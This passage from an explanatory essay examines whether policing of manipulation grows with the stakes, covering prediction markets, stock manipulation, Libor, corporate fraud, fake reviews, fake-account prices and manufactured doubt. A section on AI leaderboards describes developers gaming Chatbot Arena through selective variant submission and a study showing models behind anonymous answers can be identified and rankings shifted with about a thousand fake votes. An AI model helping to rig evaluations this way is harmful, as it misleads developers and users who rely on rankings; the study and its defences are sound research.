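The exchanges do most of the policing. Kalshi compares traders' names with lists of campaign staff in federal election records, and searches social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. ABC News reported that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter total was at least four times the 2025 quarterly average. Dai and colleagues cite figures showing that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew nearly fivefold between September 2025 and April 2026, from under $5 billion to about $24 billion.

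By these numbers, investigations have grown almost in proportion to the money. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match and only one of the two exchanges published a count. Investigations would also rise if cheating became more common, even if each cheat were no more likely to get caught. Corporate fraud is hard to measure for the same reason.

Regulators have moved more slowly than the exchanges. The main steps they had taken by early December 2026 were these:

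- From 29 January 2027, a CFTC rule will move event contracts to the reporting system for futures and make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Trading had already reached $24 billion a month nine months before the rule takes effect.
- The CFTC can ban contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a clearer procedure for these decisions, a definition of "gaming" and a test of when a contract "involves" one of the subjects.
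- The SEC is watching prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, particularly in contracts on company earnings, according to Stephanie (2026), in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*.

US law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Most of the cases above happened on Polymarket's main exchange, which bars US users, so these rules may have little effect there. Anyone can trace every trade on its public blockchain, which is how Dai and colleagues found the manipulators' wallets, but the blockchain doesn't show the owners' names.

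Challenges to Polymarket's proposed answers have grown much more slowly than the number of answers. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, about 1%. By September 2026, Jia and colleagues counted 4,334 challenges to 2.1 million proposals, about 0.2%. The two datasets may not cover exactly the same contracts, and many of the newer contracts may have been easy to settle, such as those on sports results. The challenge rate could also have fallen partly because nobody took the time to check some answers.

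## Does correction keep up with manipulation in stock markets and financial benchmarks?

Prediction markets are young, and their exchanges and regulators are still learning to police them. Stock markets are a better test of whether paid checking grows with the stakes, because they have had regulators, auditors and professional sceptics for most of a century and far more money depends on their prices.

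### How traders profit from a false share price

Allen and Gale (1992) divided stock manipulation into three kinds. In *action-based* manipulation, someone changes what the company is worth, as when a manager bets against the company's shares and then closes a profitable factory. In *information-based* manipulation, someone spreads false news. In *trade-based* manipulation, someone only buys and sells shares. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made the first two harder by barring managers from selling their own company's shares short and outlawing the spreading of false information about a company.

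Allen and Gale showed that trade-based manipulation can be profitable if other investors think the buyer may know something. This is surprising because buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the manipulator should buy high and sell low.

Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, modelled traders who have no information of their own and watch prices, volumes and rumours for signs that an insider is buying. Suppose a share is worth $15 if the company has good news and $5 if it doesn't. There is a 20% chance that an insider has good news and buys, and a 5% chance that an insider without good news buys to manipulate the price. Traders who notice the buying put the chance of good news at 80%, value the share at $13 and compete to buy it. In the paper's formula, one such trader pushes the price from $7 to $10, two push it to $11 and eleven push it to $12.50. If the insider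 was manipulating the price, the insider sells to these traders and the price later falls to $5.

More traders looking for information can therefore make manipulation more profitable. But these traders only copy what they think an insider is doing. A trader who studied the company and found it was worth $5 would sell, which would push the price the other way.

### Which shares manipulators choose

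Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases that the SEC brought between January 1990 and October 2001, but couldn't identify the market in 42 of them. In 68 cases, the shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange, where companies had to disclose much less. Only three cases involved the New York Stock Exchange, although its companies were worth far more than those on all the small markets combined. More than half of the manipulated shares were penny stocks, which are cheap, rarely traded shares in tiny companies.

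One of the over-the-counter companies, WAMEX Holdings, said it would run an electronic system for trading shares. Its share price rose from $1.375 to $22 between December 1999 and June 2000. The SEC alleged that executives and a promoter drove the price up with trades through accounts the promoter controlled, and announced funding that the company had mostly not received. They then sold 6.9 million shares for a profit of more than $24 million.

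Thin trading doesn't fully explain why manipulators prefer such shares. The NASDAQ Small Cap Market also listed small, thinly traded companies, but it had only two manipulation cases, and its disclosure rules were similar to those of NASDAQ's main market. Large companies' shares seem to have resisted manipulation even before federal rules existed. *Market Manipulation*, a study of the 1920s "stock pools", groups of traders who joined forces to move prices, found only modest short-term price rises and no evidence that the pools harmed small investors.

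Enforcement records include only the manipulators the SEC caught, and its budget limited how many it could pursue. Large companies may also attract subtler manipulation, since a 1% change in the price of a $50 billion company changes its market value by $500 million.

### When a false price becomes true

A manipulator usually loses money when the price returns to what the company is worth, and the argument that manipulators make prices more accurate depends on this. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes a case in which the company's worth moves toward the false price.

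Suppose a company is considering a project that is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $60 million. On average it gains $20 million, so the managers plan to go ahead. They also watch the share price, because some traders may know more than they do about future demand. A speculator who knows nothing about the project sells the shares short and keeps selling. The price falls, so the managers conclude that someone has bad news and cancel the project. If the speculator has shorted a tenth of the company's shares, they can gain up to $2 million from the lost $20 million. Anyone who bought the shares because the price looked too low loses money, since the cancellation has made the low price correct.

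This manipulation works only for sellers. A speculator who buys shares could push managers into a bad project, but the project would reduce the value of the speculator's own shares. The manipulation also requires an uncertain project that is not too obviously good, and managers who expect to learn from the share price. Goldstein and Guembel concluded that share prices still improve investment decisions overall, because managers would otherwise ignore them, leaving manipulators nothing to exploit.

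Enforcement cases provide little evidence of this mechanism. About 85% of Aggarwal and Wu's cases involved raising a price, and less than 1% lowering one. Restrictions on short selling may explain part of the difference, and prosecutors would struggle to distinguish a manipulative seller from an honest one who was wrong. Goldstein and Guembel thought their result justified some limits on short selling, but those limits would also restrict the short sellers who expose fraud.

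### Libor: a number that nobody could trade against

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Interest on trillions of dollars of loans rose and fell with it, as Duffie and Stein (2015) explain in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*. The total face value tied to Libor, including contracts used to bet on or hedge against changes in interest rates, was in the hundreds of trillions of dollars.

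Each day a panel of banks estimated what borrowing would cost them, and Libor was based on those estimates rather than on actual loans. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

Discarding extreme estimates limited how far one bank could move Libor. Suppose sixteen banks submit estimates one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) apart, from 2.00% to 2.15%. Libor would be 2.075%. If the lowest bank submitted 3% instead, Libor would rise by one basis point, and a submission of 10% would raise it no further. But if the four lowest banks all submitted 3%, Libor would rise by four basis points.

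Traders typically wanted to move the benchmark by only one or two basis points, according to the consultancy Oxera. On a $100 billion position, one basis point is worth $2.5 million over three months, and submitters lost nothing by giving a false estimate unless someone punished them.

The 2007 financial crisis gave banks another motive to distort their submissions, because a bank that admitted it would have to pay a high rate risked looking weak. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*, a textbook case study, notes that banks largely stopped lending to each other, so their submissions relied on judgement. At the worst of the crisis, the published rate was probably at least 25 basis points too low on average.

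As with a falsely settled bet, an outsider who noticed a false Libor rate couldn't profit by correcting it, because contracts paid according to the published rate. The people who lost from a false rate were scattered, and many borrowers gained from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Benchmark Competition Would Benefit Financial Markets* (2020) argues that Bank of England officials seem to have tolerated false submissions in 2008 to avoid further damaging confidence in the banks. If so, Libor's importance weakened the regulators' incentive to correct it.

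Enforcement eventually curbed manipulation that trading couldn't correct. In 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reports dating back to 2005, and the bank's chief executive resigned. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examined Libor submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found patterns consistent with banks manipulating them to raise trading profits and appear creditworthy. The patterns were stronger among banks that regulators later punished, and they disappeared at every bank after investigations began in 2010. Traders may have become better at hiding manipulation, but the stakes hadn't fallen, so fear of being caught probably explains much of the change.

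### Replacing estimates with transactions

Duffie and Stein proposed calculating Libor from a wider range of actual transactions and moving many contracts to other reference rates. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, called for markets to abandon Libor before 2022, as Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* reported. The last panel for dollar Libor closed in 2023.

The main US replacement for LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the median rate, weighted by loan size, on more than $1 trillion a day of overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Suppose a tenth of a $1 trillion market trades between the median and one basis point above it. Raising SOFR by one basis point would then require about $200 billion of extra borrowing at inflated rates. Overpaying by two basis points on that borrowing would cost about $111,000 a day.

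Contracts usually depend on the average of SOFR over a period, so the manipulator would have to keep distorting the rate for three months, at a cost of about $10 million. The scheme would lose money unless the manipulator had more than $400 billion of contracts depending on the rate. Lenders would also move their money to the manipulator to earn the higher rate, which would force it to borrow even more. These lenders would profit from countering the manipulation, unlike the people who doubted Libor.

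Basing a benchmark on transactions doesn't prevent manipulation if few people trade. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) describes how traders with a small market share can deliberately trade at a loss to move a published index and profit from larger positions tied to it. Libor's designers couldn't simply have switched to real loans between banks, because there were too few to produce a reliable daily rate. SOFR avoids that problem by measuring a different kind of loan. Because those loans are secured, it reveals much less about whether banks are in trouble, which investors used to infer partly from Libor.

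### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Share prices depend on company accounts, and managers have reasons to distort those too. A 2009 study by Dyck and colleagues examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or directors. Employees exposed 17% of those 152, short sellers 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%.

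Some of this effort grew with the stakes. When Dyck and colleagues weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job, and a scandal at a large company made a better story. People with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared in the weighted results. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of gathering information is a serious barrier only in smaller cases.

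Auditors had the best access but little reason to use it. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. Auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard and the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

Short sellers earn more when the company is large. Share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around a fraud's exposure, so a short seller with a $50 million position would make $10 million. Against a company worth $20 million, a trader might manage to bet only $1 million and gain $200,000, which may not cover months of investigation. This could be another reason manipulators like penny stocks. The 14.5% figure is uncertain because short sellers often hide their role, so Dyck and colleagues inferred it partly from unusual increases in bets against a company before the news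 broke.

### Paying people to report fraud

Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered, so the reward grows with the recovery. Such rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

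The evidence so far suggests that larger whistleblower rewards also bring in more cases without lowering their quality. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that after court decisions made whistleblowing more profitable, people filed more lawsuits and a higher percentage of them settled.

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated how much whistleblower lawsuits save Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. He compared spending on the treatments whistleblowers had complained about with spending on similar care that the lawsuits didn't affect. Four groups of successful lawsuits brought in $1.9 billion in settlements and reduced spending by about $18.9 billion over five years. These were among the largest successful cases, so a typical lawsuit probably saves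 less.

If whistleblowers received a fifth of the settlements, they got about $380 million, or 2% of what the programme saved by deterring fraud. A person who receives a small part of the benefit can still bring about a lot of correction, like the single large beneficiary in the contest model.

The reward has to make up for serious personal harm. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they were fired, quit under duress or had their jobs significantly changed. Successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in that sample of large companies collected $46.7 million on average, but across the cases in Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a whistleblower could expect about $140,000.

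Since 2010, people who report securities fraud have also been able to earn 10 to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects, if these exceed $1 million. Total awards don't follow the size of the market closely. The SEC awarded more than $255 million in fiscal year 2024 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and just over $60 million in fiscal year 2025 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). It received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Rewards also encourage weak claims, which someone has to sort through.

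### How much fraud remains hidden?

Dyck and colleagues' 2023 study, which estimated that only a third of corporate fraud comes to light, also compared companies above and below $750 million in assets. For securities fraud, the detection rate was 47% at large companies and 29% at small ones, partly because lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay. The other two measures available at both sizes had higher estimates at small companies, with 42% against 34% for accounting restatements and 64% against 52% for SEC accounting cases. These differences are well within the uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that detection improves with size.

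Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of US public companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021, by combining their detection rate with other researchers' estimates of the damage per case. A few cases probably account for much of that loss. *Fraud Power Laws* found that the largest 20% of detected misstatements made up 92% of the total amount misstated. Detecting a third of frauds could therefore uncover most of the money involved or very little of it, depending on whether the largest frauds are among them.

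### Why large companies' prices did better than Libor

If research grows with the stakes, the share prices of large companies should have become more informative as those companies grew. Bai, Philippon and Savov found in 2016 that, since 1960, share prices in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had become better predictors of profits three to five years ahead. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues reported in 2022 that the improvement was concentrated in large, fast-growing companies, and that smaller ones had not improved. As in Siemroth's model, traders who can place larger bets have more reason to do research. Better computers and disclosure rules could also have contributed.

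More money depended on Libor than on any company's shares, but correction did not improve comparably. Anyone who finds that a large company's shares are overpriced can bet against them and publish the reasons. With Libor, the heavy trading was in contracts that used the number, while the number came from a few banks that held many of those contracts. More contracts increased the banks' gains from distorting Libor without increasing anyone's reward for correcting it.

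Even the most heavily traded shares have a similar weakness, because managers write the accounts and choose the auditors that investors rely on. Enron was one of the largest companies in the United States when it collapsed, and its shares were easy to trade. Traders therefore had strong reason to look for the truth about its finances, but Enron controlled much of the evidence they needed.

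## Do more valuable ratings attract more fake reviews?

Online sellers also control some of the evidence people use to judge them, because they can secretly pay for reviews. A shopper who thinks a product is overrated can't bet against it, as a short seller could with a stock, and earns nothing by posting a warning.

Higher ratings raise sales because shoppers prefer products with more stars and because many sites place those products higher in search results. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), by the economist Michael Luca, estimated how much the stars displayed on Yelp, a review site for local businesses, affect restaurants' revenue. Yelp rounded each restaurant's average to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 showed 3 stars and one averaging 3.26 showed 3.5, although customers liked them about equally. Luca compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds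 and estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9%. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, half a star would be worth $25,000 to $45,000 in sales. The effect came from independent restaurants, probably because diners already know what to expect from a chain.

### Which businesses post fakes?

Independent restaurants have more to gain from a better rating than chains do, and *Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that they are more likely to fake reviews. The paper counted a review as fake if Yelp's software had filtered it out as suspicious, which it did to about 16% of restaurant reviews. Restaurants were also more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and more likely to receive unfavourable fakes when they faced more competition. The software may have misclassified some reviews, but businesses that Yelp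 caught trying to buy reviews in a sting showed similar patterns.

Hotel reviews can be tested for fakes without relying on a filter. Anyone can review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through the site in the previous six months. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared the reviews of 2,931 hotels on both sites. Because the two sites have different users, a gap between a hotel's ratings is weak evidence of fake reviews, so they checked whether the gap was larger where owners had more reason to cheat.

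The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake bad reviews than an isolated one. The second result is harder to explain without faking, because TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, but they are unlikely to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. Both estimates compare types of hotel, so they don't show how many reviews are fake in total.

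The difference between small and large owners may have more to do with what they could lose than with what they could gain. A fake review helps one hotel, but TripAdvisor can punish every hotel with the same owner, as it did with an Irish hotel group. Suppose a fake review is worth $500 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed, and exposure costs the owner $50,000 per hotel. The expected loss is $50 for an owner with one hotel and $2,050 for an owner with 41, so only the first would profit from the fake. Reputation may restrain large drug companies in the same way, as Adda and colleagues suggested.

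These comparisons show only that businesses with more to gain and less to lose fake more reviews. The researchers didn't observe how much faking increases when a rating becomes, say, twice as valuable to the same business, so the comparisons don't give an elasticity.

### What happens after a seller buys reviews?

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed sellers buying reviews, so they did not have to infer fakes from ratings. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers usually asked members to buy the product, post a five-star review and then collect a full refund. Research assistants identified about 1,500 of these products, and the team tracked them on Amazon.

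After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more, so the fake reviews may not have caused the whole increase. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 allowed a cleaner comparison. For 74 products whose sellers happened to recruit around that time, the number of reviews barely grew and sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the sales rank of similar products that kept their fake reviews improved by about 16%.

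The gains were temporary. Sales fell after recruitment stopped, and average ratings ended up lower than when it began. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for these products, but the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* reports a similar delay in app stores, where fake reviews often change rankings and sales well before the stores' filters catch them.

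### Do better sellers fake more?

Dellarocas (2006) showed in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* that fake reviews can make ratings more or less informative, depending on which sellers fake the most. Suppose honest customers would give one product 4 stars and another 3.4. If only the better product's seller buys fakes and adds 0.6 stars, the gap doubles, and shoppers can tell the products apart more easily. If only the worse product's seller does so, both products show 4 stars.

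If two sellers add the same number of fake reviews, shoppers can allow for it, as lenders can when all their borrowers game the system equally. But neither seller can stop alone, because its product would look worse than it is. Dellarocas called this a "rat race" and found that, when honest opinions are precise enough, every seller would be better off if nobody could fake reviews.

Better sellers might post more fake reviews if an extra star is worth more to a product that already has a high rating, for instance because the top few search results get most of the sales. Mayzlin (2006), in *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion, that firms with worse products spend more on promotion disguised as customers' opinions.

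The evidence mostly supports Mayzlin's version. He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, one-star reviews increased most among products less than 60 days old, which have the most reason to need help getting noticed. Two months after recruitment ended, more than 20% of those products' ratings were one-star. If good sellers were using fakes to get noticed, their ratings should have stayed high. Some of the one-star reviews may reflect customers' anger at being misled as well as the product's quality. The products also had slightly higher ratings than their competitors when He and colleagues first saw them recruiting, though earlier fakes could have caused that.

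Sellers of worse products also need fewer extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review. Suppose two products sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other, better one costs $20. After refunding the reviewer and paying tax and fees, the seller of the cheaply made product spends about $19 on each fake review and earns $8 from each genuine sale. That seller needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review to break even, while the seller of the better product needs 8.1. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, gaming ability is greatest where quality is lowest, as they suspected was the case for online sellers.

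### What does each fake cost?

When opening an account on a site is free, one person can pretend to be many. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, argued that a system can't reliably prevent such attacks without a trusted authority that checks identities. An honest customer writes one review, but an attacker can write as many as the cost of opening accounts allows.

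Requiring a purchase raises the cost of posting a fake review. On Expedia, a fake guest also has to pay by card, which makes them easier to trace. The Amazon sellers got around the requirement by refunding their reviewers, whose reviews then carried the label "Verified Purchase". The requirement works better against attacks on competitors, because the competitor keeps the money. A fake one-star review of a competitor's $25 product costs about $27, and any lost sales may go to several other sellers. For these reasons, He and colleagues expected few such attacks on Amazon, whereas Mayzlin and colleagues found signs of them on TripAdvisor.

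Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes fake reviews more expensive when its price and production cost rise, but not when more people shop for it. If price and production cost both rise tenfold, each extra sale earns ten times as much and each fake costs ten times as much, so the number of extra sales needed to break even stays the same. If ten times as many people shop for the product at the same price, a fake reaches more buyers at no extra cost.

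Honest reviews can offset this. If a site shows a simple average, raising a rating from 4.2 to 4.5 stars takes 27 five-star fakes when the product has 45 reviews and 270 when it has 450. At about $19 each, those fakes cost about $520 and $5,200. If the number of honest reviews grows in proportion to sales, so does the cost of changing the rating. This may be one reason Luca and Zervas found more faking by restaurants with few reviews. Honest reviews offer less protection if a site gives recent reviews more weight.

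LLMs make review text nearly free to produce. *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (Meng et al., 2025) found that people distinguished real reviews from LLM-written ones only 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and that LLMs did no better. This matters most on sites where anyone can post. On Amazon, writing was never the main expense, since sellers were already giving reviewers the product. Platforms can also look for suspicious patterns in who posts. A test that examined reviewers instead of text was 93% accurate, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

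LLMs may also make existing fake reviews more influential. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that AI-written summaries of a product's reviews lean toward the opinions in fake ones. Length could contribute, since the reviews Amazon deleted in He and colleagues' sample were about a fifth longer than the others.

### Do platforms and regulators keep up?

Amazon blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024), and more than 275 million in 2024, according to a later Amazon statement. For 2025, it gave only a rough figure of "hundreds of millions". As with Kalshi's investigations, a rising total could reflect more cheating or better detection.

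Amazon earns a commission on sales that fake reviews bring in, but it loses if shoppers stop trusting its ratings. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) combines data on products that bought fake reviews with a survey of how common shoppers think such reviews are, and simulates what would happen under different policies. It finds that fake reviews harm shoppers and, in the end, the platform. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, sellers who bought fake reviews sold 27.2% more units, while honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer despite cutting their prices.

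In the simulations, quietly removing fake reviews reduced the platform's revenue more in the short run than any other policy, because it ended the inflated sales without making shoppers more trusting. The most profitable policy was to convince shoppers that enforcement was strict while blocking only enough fakes to make this believable. The platform is best placed to remove fakes, but it therefore gets only part of the benefit of removing them.

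Governments have added penalties. Since April 2025, UK law has automatically banned fake reviews and paid reviews that aren't clearly labelled, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can act against them. The CMA checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In March 2026 it opened investigations into five businesses, without having concluded that any had broken the law. According to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, these are the first formal fake-review cases under the new law, and fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover, so the maximum fine grows with the company.

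A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule from October 2024 allows penalties of almost $52,000 per violation, so a seller's risk grows with the number of fakes. Suppose a fake review of the cheaply made $25 product brings five extra sales and earns the seller about $21 after the cost of the fake. A 1-in-2,500 chance of paying the maximum penalty would cancel that profit. But 84% of the sellers that He and colleagues could match to US trademark records were in China, where a US regulator would struggle to collect penalties.

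### Leaderboards for AI models

Public rankings of AI models are rating systems whose stakes rose within a few years. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched one of them, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers began to advertise their rankings, and in May 2025 the company that had taken over the site raised $100 million from investors.

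A developer can raise its ranking by choosing which version of a model to submit. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model, and they changed their rules.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. The site allowed some developers to do this and publish only the best result. If 27 variants were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 8 points for the best of three. Fresh votes after the release would reduce this error. But if the variants really differ,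 choosing the best one also finds a model that voters prefer.

The operators disputed the analysis, denied that it was unfair for some developers to run more tests than others, and invited every developer to submit more models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models. The market for AI models has a few large developers, so a competitor, unlike a shopper on Amazon, can gain enough from a fairer ranking to make checking it worthwhile.

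The site hides models' names partly to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time, and that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings in a simulated copy of the site. The researchers and the site's operators worked together on defences, including logins and tests to block automated voting, which make each fake vote more expensive, as Expedia's booking rule does for reviews. The company has since started selling evaluations to AI developers, so, like Amazon, it now earns money from the businesses whose ratings it has to police.

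## Who pays for false claims online, and who checks them?

People who want to spread a political rumour or a health scare need fake accounts, as do sellers who buy reviews. Most platforms try to block fake accounts by requiring new users to enter a code texted to their phone number. Vendors get around this by keeping thousands of SIM cards, receiving the code on one and selling it to the customer. The price of that service is one of the few costs of distortion that researchers can observe directly.

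### What a fake account costs

In July 2024, University of Cambridge researchers launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these prices. According to its *Methodology*, they ranked 17 vendors by web traffic, picked several of the busiest whose prices and stock they could download, and averaged the prices, giving more weight to numbers in greater supply.

Over the next year a verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which summarises the team's December 2025 paper in *Science*. Verifications cost more in Japan because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and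 another's more than 90%. At 26 cents a number, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second.

The team also looked at prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link with elections on social media platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to Telegram and WhatsApp showing users each other's phone numbers, which means a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about a US election was registered in Russia.

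Extra demand from political campaigns may explain the rise, but prices also go up when supply falls. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a test conducted for a NATO research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) concluded that higher account prices partly reflect platforms' efforts to block fake accounts. Platforms sometimes increase those efforts before a vote, as TikTok did by adding automatic measures for the European elections, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026).

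The size of the price rise doesn't show how many more accounts people bought, either. If vendors offer 2% more numbers for every 1% rise in price, a 12% increase means about 25% more sales. If they have a fixed number of SIM cards, sales don't rise. Facebook's flat price doesn't rule out a lot of political buying, because buyers can use numbers from every country at once. Some customers may not be manipulators. One vendor told reporters that it serves software testers, marketers and people protecting their privacy, according to The Jerusalem Post.

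Ten thousand Telegram accounts cost about $8,900 at the average price, so a 12% increase adds about $1,070, which is too little to deter buyers.

### Advertisers and governments

Advertisers pay for many false claims without meaning to. A website earns money when an advertising network places adverts on it, and the network often doesn't check whether the site's stories are true. In 2019 the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit group, estimated that about 20,000 disinformation sites earned $235 million a year this way. *Wired* magazine profiled a Macedonian teenager who made nearly $16,000 from two pro-Trump sites between August and November 2016, in a country where the average monthly salary was $371.

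This income depends on clicks, so a false story about a celebrity earns as much as an equally popular one about a vaccine, even though beliefs about the vaccine matter much more. Higher stakes increase the publisher's income only if they attract more readers.

Governments and political campaigns pay for false claims to get a particular result. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 US election. US prosecutors alleged that it belonged to a wider project, only partly aimed at the United States, with a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016 and a proposed budget of more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018. They put the proposed budget for the first half of 2018 at more than $10 million, or about $1.7 million a month, so the budget didn't fall after the presidential election.

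Vendors of fake engagement earn much less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced payments to two of them and estimated that one received about $265,000 over two years and the other about $124,000. The paid accounts mostly promoted non-political material, such as cryptocurrency scams and commercial offers, though political material has increased each year. State agencies may also run their own accounts, which would not appear in these figures.

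### Manufactured doubt

Companies that defend a harmful product have a third reason to pay. They can keep selling it as long as its safety seems an open question, even if they convince no one that it is safe. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson summed up this strategy as "Doubt is our product". In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, US tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. The research body they founded spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the next four decades, much of it on genuine studies of other causes of disease.

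Casting doubt on science can cost far less. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz reported in 2016 that a sugar industry group paid Harvard scientists $6,500 in the 1960s, about $49,000 in 2016 money, for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. A leading medical journal published the review without mentioning the payment. By contrast, the sociologist Robert Brulle estimated in 2014 that 91 US organisations opposing action on climate change had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. That is an upper limit on what they spent on climate change, since many of them also work on other issues.

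Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020) models how such campaigns can work without anyone faking a result. Scientists in the model can use an established option, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that is slightly better. Those who favour the new option test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers only read results. A propagandist can either run studies and publish only those that favour the established option, or pass on only the genuine results from other scientists that happen to favour it. Either way, policymakers can become confident that the worse option is better while the scientists reach the right answer.

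The size of the studies matters a great deal. Suppose the established option works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, and scientists test the new one 1,000 times in total. A policymaker reads three laboratories' results directly, plus everything the propagandist passes on, and pools them:

| How scientists divide the 1,000 tests | Studies in which the new option does worse than 50% | Success rate the policymaker sees |
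|---|---|---|
| 100 laboratories, 10 tests each | 26 | 37% |
| 10 laboratories, 100 tests each | 1 or 2 | 52% |

In the first row, the policymaker rejects the better option. Adding another 100 small laboratories would make this worse, because the propagandist could choose from twice as many misleading results while the policymaker still read the results of only three laboratories directly. More truth-seeking can therefore help a propagandist if it takes the form of many small studies. The policymaker would do better with fewer, larger studies, or by reading all the results instead of a selection.

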